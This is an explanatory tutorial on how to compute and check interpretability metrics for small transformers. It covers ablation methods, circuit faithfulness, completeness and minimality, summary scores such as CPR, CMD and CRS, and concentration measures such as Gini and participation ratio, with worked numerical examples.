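# How to check metrics of circuit localisation and feature concentration in small transformers

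## Circuits, ablation and the two claims to be scored

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of it studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers often pick a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, look for the parts of the model that produce it, and report a number as evidence. The number may support a claim of localisation, that the behaviour depends on a small, identifiable part of the model, or a claim of concentration, that a few units hold most of the effect, weight or activation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning, editing, steering and selective fine-tuning among the uses of a localised part, so a misleading score can lead researchers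 to change the wrong part of the model.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Inside a transformer, each token position has a vector that runs through all the layers, the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP layers act on it. An attention head reads the streams at its own and earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and adds a vector to the stream at its own position. An MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, reads and updates the stream at one position only. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer in two steps, which without the normalisation amount to:

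x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each component only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the initial token vector and everything the components wrote. A final matrix converts that sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Apart from a final normalisation, each head therefore adds its own contribution to each logit, called its direct effect. It may also have an indirect effect, through later components that read what it wrote.

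The heads and MLP layers are the nodes of a graph, and an edge runs from each node to any later node that reads its output. Because the residual stream accumulates every output, each head has an edge to every head in every later layer. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 edges between heads alone. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. Its relative size depends on what is counted. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position.

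### One prompt and the logit difference

That circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

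The logit difference is a weaker test than whether the model answers correctly. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, took the model's most likely token from the whole vocabulary as its answer. GPT-2 small was right on 92% of their IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study where GPT-2 small goes wrong.

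Wang and colleagues explain the model's behaviour mainly through three groups of heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use this to turn later heads' attention away from "John". Name mover heads, close to the output, attend to the remaining name and copy it.

### Three kinds of ablation

Researchers test whether a head matters by replacing its output and running the rest of the model. In the prompt above, a name mover head's output at the last position raises the logit of "Mary".

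Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. This removes the information about Mary, but also any constant that the head adds on every prompt, which later components may depend on. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The average retains the information that a name should come next, but not which name. Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on one other prompt. If that prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the head now raises the logit of "John", so the intervention both removes support for the right answer and adds support for the wrong one.

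How strongly each replacement affects the signal depends on the data. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all the replacements on one scale, defined for a prompt and a counterpart with the opposite answer. On this scale, +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the counterpart, and 0 is the midpoint, where no information about the answer remains. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the prompt and −1 on the counterpart. The midpoint is 1, so setting the activation to zero puts it at −0.5 on the scale, halfway from the midpoint to the counterpart's value. This partly reverses the signal that the researcher meant to delete, which is one reason a circuit's score depends on the ablation used.

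### Ways of finding a circuit

The basic tool is activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on the original prompt, one on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and one in which a single component takes its value from the other run. The change in the output is that component's effect. Testing every edge this way requires a separate run for each.

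Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate. For an edge from u to v it computes

score(u→v) = (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and the corrupted prompt, xᵥ is the input of v, and m is the task measure, for instance the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield such an attribution score for every edge, but the estimate treats the model as linear around one point. The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original activations (Mueller and colleagues use five), which costs more and copes better with curvature.

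Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) searches without the linear estimate. It starts from the full graph, tries removing one edge at a time, and permanently drops an edge if the task measure stays within a set tolerance. The remaining edges form the circuit. The search requires one forward pass for each candidate edge.

Pruning with learned masks gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent. The training objective rewards agreement with the full model and penalises the number of open edges. After training, a threshold on these numbers determines which edges are kept. The training objective can be the same as the metric later used to grade the circuit.

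A claim may also concern units smaller than a head. Ferrando and colleagues report that "feature" usually, though not always, means a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations represent, often as a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns candidates for such directions. It encodes an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. Researchers then treat each entry in the list as a feature, though it may not match a unit that the model uses. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the vector at locating the variables of a task.

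### Few heads and a backup

A claim that localises a function to one part of a model can be tested by ablating everything else or by ablating only that part. Wang and colleagues illustrate how these tests can give conflicting results with the example of a model that has two identical circuits but needs only one. Either circuit is sufficient by itself, so ablating just one changes nothing.

Something close to this happened in GPT-2 small when the same team ablated all the name mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now copied the name to the output, and the team called the eight most influential ones "backup name mover heads". *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar result for induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between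 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured gain from induction.

This phenomenon is generally called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating a whole attention layer led another to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found that the compensation was incomplete on average, but varied erratically from token to token and was sometimes larger than the effect it replaced. Some of it came from the final normalisation, which amplifies the remaining signal.

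Ahmad and colleagues dispute that any units switch on in response to an intervention. In four models that judge statements true or false, they varied the strength of an intervention on the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect, then measured the contributions of later units. The contributions of 68 of the 81 units changed linearly with intervention strength. Of these 68 units, 52 were counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths predicted the contributions at two held-out strengths fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The evidence is weaker for IOI, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the linear relationship.

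The disagreement affects how to interpret a small loss. If a backup becomes active only after the damage, the small loss understates how much the intact model relied on the ablated head. If a counterweight was already cancelling most of the head's output in the intact model, the loss is close to the head's net contribution. One ablation at one strength cannot distinguish these cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups more directly by ablating the primary heads first and then rescoring the remaining ones.

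### Concentrated scores, small effects

A claim of concentration describes how unevenly some quantity is spread, but that quantity can have little to do with how much the model's output depends on each component. For example, a handful of heads may hold nearly all of the direct effect, but this doesn't establish what would happen if they were removed. Rushing and Nanda found that one head in Pythia-410M, a small open model, had sizeable direct effects on many tokens, yet these bore no clear relation to the change in the logit when the head was ablated. They suggest that self-repair may offset the ablation of such heads almost entirely.

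Attention can mislead in the same way. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On one dataset, two heads in its first layer attended equally narrowly, each with a normalised entropy of 0.22 (lower means more concentrated). Ablating one had a large effect on that dataset, while ablating the other had almost none.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) ranks heads by how far each pushes the output towards one of two answers, then tests sets of heads by intervention, because normalisation and later layers can change a head's effect. The prompts to Pythia-410M contained two symbols in varying numbers, and the paper measured how the model's preference between two answer words shifted as the counts changed. Ablating a single head removed 91% of this shift when all copies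 of one symbol came first, while ablating twelve heads removed 66% when the order was reversed. How localised a behaviour is can therefore depend on the inputs, even within one model and one task.

### What makes a metric valid

A metric is valid if its score tracks the property it is named after, not just the procedure used to compute it. Repeatability is a weaker requirement, because a procedure can return the same number every time and still measure something else.

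*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists common metrics alongside the assumptions they leave untested. For activation patching, the usual evidence is a change in the logit difference, and the untested assumption is that the change runs only through the pathway in question. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives an example involving concentration. It tests whether a model, when explaining its answer, draws on the cue that swayed that answer. For the explanation, the 24 highest-scoring components recovered the effect at 2.42 times the random level. This was close to the ratio for the answer itself, where a real pathway from the cue exists. The paper does not accept this concentration as evidence that the explanation draws on the cue, because a measure that responds to general importance produces a small set of high-scoring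 components whether or not any of them carries the cue.

The problem is easy to compute for a hypothetical model with eight heads. A head's effect is the share of the logit difference that disappears when a researcher ablates only that head.

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Running total | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

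The effects are concentrated, with three of the eight heads accounting for 90% of the total. The table cannot establish whether the behaviour depends on those three, because it gives only the effects of ablating heads one at a time. If the effects add up, ablating heads 1, 2 and 3 together leaves 0.10 of the logit difference. If head 8 is a backup that contributes 0.30 only once all three are gone, the same ablation leaves 0.40. The table is identical in both cases, including the zero for head 8, and so is any concentration score computed from it. Such a score can be a valid measure of how unequal the single-head effects are, but not of dependence on the top three heads, because it gives the same value for two models that differ fourfold in how much of the logit difference remains without those heads.

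## Scoring how well a small circuit accounts for a behaviour

The two hypothetical models behind that table differ only when a researcher ablates heads 1, 2 and 3 in the same run. Circuit scores are based on joint ablations of this kind. To compute a score, a researcher chooses, usually in this order, the task measure, the type of ablation, whether to work with nodes or edges, the circuit sizes to test, and how to reduce the results to one number.

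### The task measure and the ablation

A task measure assigns a number to the model's output. Studies of IOI mostly use the logit difference. Other options are the probability of the correct token, the share of prompts on which the correct token ranks first, and the KL divergence, which measures how much the ablated model's next-token probabilities differ from the full model's. These measures can disagree. If an ablation makes the model more confident in the right answer, the logit difference improves, the KL divergence gets worse, and the share of correct answers may not change.

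How to score a circuit depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that improve performance on a task, and finding every part that affects it, including those that make the answer worse. Researchers sometimes select components for one goal and score them by the other. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two "negative name mover heads", which lower the logit of the name they attend to. A full account of IOI has to include these heads, but a circuit without them can have a larger logit difference.

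The ablation involves more than the replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break it down into six choices:

- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons or features)
- whether to intervene on nodes, edges or whole paths
- which value to substitute
- at which token positions
- whether to remove the signal from an original prompt or restore it in a corrupted one
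- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Besides zero, mean and resampling ablation, researchers sometimes add random noise to the token vectors at the input, or use "optimal ablation", which substitutes the constant that reduces the model's performance least. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation, because zero has no special meaning in the model.

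The last two of the six choices combine into four tests:

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Original | Ablate everything else | Performance holds |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's original activations | Performance returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | Performance stays low |

The two middle tests both check whether the circuit is enough for the task. Ablating every edge outside the circuit is the stricter test, because when the circuit's activations are only restored in a corrupted run, their information can still reach the output through those edges.

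### Faithfulness

Write m(X) for the average task measure when the components in X run normally, with everything else ablated. The usual formula for faithfulness is then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where C is the circuit, "full" is the whole model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the intact one. Nothing keeps the score within this range. A circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer can overshoot and score above 1, and one that favours the wrong answer can fall below 0.

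Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap |m(full) − m(C)|. Their circuit had a gap of 0.46 against a full logit difference of 3.56, so they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. This percentage counts a logit difference of zero as 0% performance. The formula above counts m(empty) as 0%, and m(empty) can be far from zero under resampling ablation. Suppose m(full) is 3.56, and substituting activations from prompts with the names swapped gives an m(empty) of −3.56. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 does not favour either name, yet its faithfulness is 3.56/7.12 = 0.5.

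There is no agreed threshold for calling a circuit faithful. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy through language models, requires a circuit to recover at least 85% of the difference between the original and the corrupted run. The paper does not cap values at 100%, and its threshold has no upper limit, so a circuit that recovers 150% would also pass, even though it behaves quite differently from the model.

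### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit may omit components that the model also uses. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two further criteria. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of it, the gap

|m(C∖K) − m(full∖K)|

is small, where ∖K means that the researcher has also ablated K. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. If a researcher has found only one of two identical circuits, setting K to the whole of it leaves nothing on the left, while the full model still works on the right, so the gap is large.

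Even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The team tried random subsets, whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and a greedy search that added one component at a time to widen the gap. The first two produced small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

The team also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the team's proposed circuit, so the naive circuit would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, though a greedy search for subsets to remove found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the full model.

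Minimality requires that every component v in the circuit matters in some setting. For each v there should be a subset K of the other components such that

|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

is large. K is there because a head with a duplicate appears useless until the duplicate is gone. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, but some only just, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

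Both definitions have counterexamples. Niels and Iván, in a post from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research programme, describe a model that adds up the outputs of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly. The other two always output +1 and −1, so they cancel out. Under zero ablation, the performance of each circuit is:

| Circuit | A, +1, −1 | A, +1 | A, −1 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

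The full set counts as minimal because removing any single node ruins performance, even though removing both constants would do no harm. Node A alone also passes all three criteria. The circuit of A and +1 fails completeness, and removing +1 makes it complete. If a researcher treats the two constants as one node, the full set is no longer minimal, so whether it counts as minimal depends on how finely the graph divides the model. In this exact form, the example requires zero ablation, because mean or resampling ablation would replace each constant with itself.

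Niels and Iván also note that faithfulness is the special case of completeness where K is empty, so an unfaithful circuit is always incomplete, but a faithful one can be incomplete too. To be complete, a circuit must include every dormant backup. They regard this requirement as a design decision with arguments on both sides.

They propose testing minimality by removing groups of nodes as well as single nodes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour's circuit shrinks, did this exhaustively where circuits were small enough. In five of the seven such cases on IOI, a smaller subset of the circuit was still faithful.

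Later work often replaces the search over subsets with a single ablation of the whole circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares the result with ablating the entire model. Scaled in the same way as faithfulness, this gives

completeness(C) = (m(full∖C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it eliminates the behaviour. This score corresponds to the original criterion with K equal to the whole circuit. It takes little compute, but it skips the smaller subsets, where Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to look for the largest gaps.

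### Nodes or edges

A researcher may claim that head a feeds head b and that b feeds head c. A node-level test of this claim ablates every head except a, b and c. This leaves open the direct connection from a to c, which is not part of the claim and which an edge-level test would also ablate.

The IOI circuit is a set of edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit recovered a substantially larger share of the logit difference. The median was well above 100% with mean ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the setting closest to the original hypothesis. The extra edges that the node-level test left intact must therefore have been lowering the logit difference, and the circuit as drawn reproduces the model less closely than the 87% figure suggests.

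Makou and colleagues found a large effect in the opposite direction. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They scored each circuit twice, once with only its own edges and once with every outgoing edge of any node that was the source of at least one circuit edge. Including the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit could look accurate because of connections that ACDC had discarded.

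The level, nodes or edges, also matters when researchers compare circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap in Gemma-3-12B. Nodes overlapped much more than edges, since different tasks used the same heads and MLP layers but partly different connections between them.

Comparing a node circuit with an edge circuit requires a common unit of size. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and count part of a node in proportion:

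size(C) = sum over edges (u, v) in C of (dimensions of u in the circuit / all dimensions of u)

One measure of a circuit's size is its weighted edge count divided by the number of edges in the model. If a circuit includes 192 of the 768 dimensions of a head's output, and the head has 100 outgoing edges, those edges count as 25. Node circuits score as large on this measure because each head adds connections that the task may not need.

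### CPR and CMD

Most methods produce a ranking, which a researcher can cut off at any size. Scoring just one size makes the comparison depend on the cut-off. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges) and summarise the curve with two areas. With f(k) for the faithfulness of the circuit that holds a share k of the edges,

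CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR is suitable when the goal is to find components that help with the task, and CMD when the goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour. In practice, the trapezoidal rule approximates both areas by joining neighbouring measurements with straight lines.

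Take two hypothetical methods measured at five sizes:

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Curve B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.225 |

For equally spaced sizes, the trapezoidal rule multiplies the spacing by the sum of the values, with the first and last values halved:

CPR of A = 0.25 × (0 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.1 + 0.5) = 0.90

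CMD of A = 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.25

Curve A scores better on CPR and curve B scores better on CMD because of overshoot. When curves never rise above 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, so the two measures must rank them the same way. Any area above 1 increases both measures, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

B's better CMD also depends on the numerical rule. Between sizes 0.25 and 0.5, curve A rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and crosses 1 halfway. The rule above misses this crossing because A is 0.2 away from 1 at both ends, and the rule treats that distance as constant in between. The exact area between A's straight segments and 1 is 0.225, the same as B's. Small differences in CMD can therefore come from the spacing of the sizes.

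Both areas weight every percentage point of circuit size equally, so large circuits dominate. With the ten sizes above, circuits of up to 2% of the edges get only about 3% of the weight. The complete model gets 25%, although its faithfulness is 1 by definition.

### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add two measures and a different summary, alongside a new method for finding circuits. The measure they call "kill" captures necessity, how much of the behaviour disappears when a researcher replaces the circuit's activations with those from a counterpart prompt:

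kill(C) = (m(full) − m(full∖C)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

A score of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate component. The formula equals 1 minus the later version of completeness. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* also uses this formula and calls it N(C). In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main experiments, the candidates are attention heads only, so the "empty" model still has working MLP layers. They also left MLP layers out of their kill and net tests on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, because replacing just the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small removed the model's ability to do any of the tasks.

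Because of self-repair, a low kill score does not show that the intact model made little use of the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the effect of replacing the name movers was 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When the researchers held various later components at their original values so that they could not compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Kill does not hold any components at their original values.

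A high kill score can also mislead, since a circuit may consist of heads that many tasks share. "Net" measures task specificity by subtracting the damage to other tasks:

net(C) = min(1, kill(C)) − average over other tasks j of max(0, killⱼ(C))

Suppose removing an IOI circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on IOI and 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 on three other tasks. The −0.2 is an improvement, so it counts as zero to keep it from cancelling out damage elsewhere. The average damage is 0.4/3 = 0.13, and the net score is 0.9 − 0.13 = 0.77. In Qwen3-1.7B, one attribution method came close to the best kill scores on four of five tasks but had negative net scores on three, and its top-ranked heads recurred across tasks. The net score also depends on the choice of comparison tasks. For example, a circuit for subject-verb agreement would probably look more specific next to arithmetic than next to another grammar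 task.

The circuit recognition score (CRS) replaces the area under a curve with a weighted average over the tested sizes:

CRS = Σ wⱼ min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

Here h is the faithfulness, kill or net curve, ℓⱼ is the j-th size, and the weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. Going from 1% to 2% of the model therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. With Mueller and colleagues' ten sizes, circuits of up to 2% of the model get about half the total weight. Values of h above 1 count as 1.

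In the worked example, CRS leaves out size 0 because 0 has no logarithm. The remaining four sizes have weights of 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.29, so CRS is 0.93 for curve A and 0.86 for curve B. Curve A scores higher because it is ahead at the two smaller sizes and its overshoot no longer counts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a real pair of faithfulness curves, for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, whose order depends on the summary. One recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. The other stays at zero until the circuit holds about 1% of the candidates, then overshoots. They give CMD as 1 − CMD, so that higher is better throughout:

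| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores slightly higher on both areas but far lower on CRS. The early curve is better evidence of localisation because it shows a small working circuit. However, its higher CRS depends on weights chosen on the assumption that small circuits matter most. CRS is also capped, so a circuit at 1.2 counts the same as one at 1.0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting several summaries of each curve, along with necessity and task specificity.

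### How far ablation details move the score

All of these measures start from m(C) or m(full∖C), which depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration of how much this matters. They took the published IOI circuit, left it unchanged, and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Share of logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
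| Use resampling instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ablate at all token positions, not just the specified ones | Lower |
| Use prompts in BABA instead of ABBA order | Higher |
| Average over more prompts for the mean ablation | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

ABBA and BABA refer to the order of the names, where A is the correct answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an ABBA prompt, and swapping the first two names makes it BABA.

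The last row of the table concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. One can instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25 = 89%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right name have small denominators, so they can dominate the average of the percentages. Both methods are still used. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* averages the fractions of single prompts, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides averages.

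Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, so an average of 87% can hide prompts where the circuit fails and others where it overshoots. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to report the worst case as well.

They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model with no MLP layers. Its edge-level score was much better with mean ablation than with resampling ablation, and fell when the test took into account the token positions that the circuit specifies. The other recalls which of three sports a player is known for. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, which is chance, while resampling reduced it to 0% because the substituted activations always came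 from a player of a different sport. The circuit's own accuracy also differed greatly between the two ablation methods. The original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls facts, not a full circuit, so this result does not refute their findings.

The choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit, as a model with a known algorithm shows. Tracr compiles programs directly into the weights of tiny transformers. In one Tracr model, which computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x", one connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which substitutes identical positions and so changes nothing. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself define a best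 circuit, because the ablation is part of the task.

Later studies mostly agree. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted new IOI circuits from GPT-2, each with 5% of the edges, and again found higher faithfulness on BABA prompts. A circuit found on ABBA prompts scored 0.20 on BABA prompts and −0.12 on ABBA prompts. A circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.12 on BABA and −0.25 on ABBA.

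*Circuit Condensation* used resampling ablation to find circuits for the Python documentation task, then tested them under mean ablation. A 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that scores are more sensitive to the ablation method when a larger share of edges is ablated, which would make the smallest circuits the most sensitive.

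*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares mean ablation with a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which requires, among other things, that a supposedly irrelevant component can take any value it had on the pretraining data without changing the result. In early experiments, this condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. In the same paper, mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching, probably because patching from a matched prompt preserves whatever the two prompts share, so the circuit can leave out the parts that carry this shared information.

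Different ablations sometimes give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples imply adding one to every sum, and ablated the heads it identified as responsible for the extra one. Zero ablation, mean ablation and prompt-by-prompt replacement all reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. This agreement supports the claim that those heads add the extra one, but smaller differences between the ablations would not show up in scores of 0% and 100%.

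### What to fix before seeing a result

If a researcher tries several of these variants and reports the best score, that score partly reflects the search over variants. According to Miller and colleagues, edge circuits need edge ablations, and circuits with specified token positions need tests at those positions. The choice of replacement value depends on what the circuit is claimed to do. If it is supposed to include the decision that a name comes next, zero ablation is appropriate. If it only has to choose between names, mean ablation over similar prompts with other names is enough.

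The other choices need a written decision in advance:

- the task measure, and whether to average before or after dividing
- the prompts that supply the replacement values, and how many
- the candidate components, and the comparison tasks for net
- the circuit sizes, the summary and its numerical rule
- the pass mark, with an upper limit if overshoot counts as failure

Mueller and colleagues fix the counterpart of every prompt in their benchmark because changing the counterpart changes the task. For example, if the counterpart contains a random name, the model only has to prefer the right name to a random one. The benchmark also has a private test set, which nobody can use to tune a method.

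Any remaining tuning should use data that cannot favour the hypothesis. To compare circuits for rare and common words, Makou and colleagues tried 11 values of ACDC's tolerance on a control set of mixed words, picked one for each model, and used that value for every group of words. Differences between the groups therefore could not come from separate tuning.

The plan should also include the number of repetitions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues retrained their method with at least five random seeds for each model and task, and added more if its margin over a baseline was indistinguishable from zero after the first five. They point out that this makes the number of runs depend on the result, so a margin that became clear only after the extra runs is weaker evidence than one from a number of runs fixed in advance.

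## Scoring how concentrated a computation or feature is

Circuit scores test a chosen set of components by ablating it. A concentration score instead summarises how uneven a list of numbers is, with one number for each unit. It often needs no extra runs of the model, so researchers can compute it throughout training or for thousands of features. The score depends on the formula, which units are in the list, and what the numbers measure.

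### Five formulas and one list

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the non-negative numbers, and let pᵢ = xᵢ / Σx be unit i's share of the total. The eight heads in the earlier example had effects of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 1, so each effect is also a share.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. The top-2 share here is 0.80, but two heads with 0.40 each would give the same value.

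The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes the whole list into account. With the numbers in ascending order,

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

G = (0 − 0.05 − 0.06 − 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.30 + 1.00 + 4.20) / 8 = 0.675

The score is 0 when all n units have equal values and 1 − 1/n when one unit holds the whole total, so the maximum for eight heads is 0.875.

Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the numbers with the square root of their summed squares:

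Hoyer = (√n − Σx / √Σx²) / (√n − 1) = (2.83 − 1.56) / 1.83 = 0.70

It runs from 0 for equal units to 1 for a single active one.

The last two measures count units. Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 1.22 here. Its exponential, 3.4, is the number of equally strong heads that would have the same entropy. The participation ratio is

PR = 1 / Σ pᵢ² = 1 / 0.413 = 2.4

It is also an effective number of heads, but it is lower because squaring gives large shares more weight. For both counts, a lower value means more concentration.

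Papers use the name "inverse participation ratio" for different formulas. It usually means Σ pᵢ², which rises with concentration and cannot exceed 1. *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also measures concentration by an inverse participation ratio. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reports values of 52.7 and 4.1 under the same name. Because these exceed 1, they must be effective numbers, which fall as concentration rises.

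### Adding and splitting heads

Two changes to the example leave the computation the same. The first adds eight inert heads, each with an effect of 0. The second splits the largest head into two, each with an effect of 0.30.

| Measure | Original | Eight inert heads added | Largest head split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 share | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gini | 0.675 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
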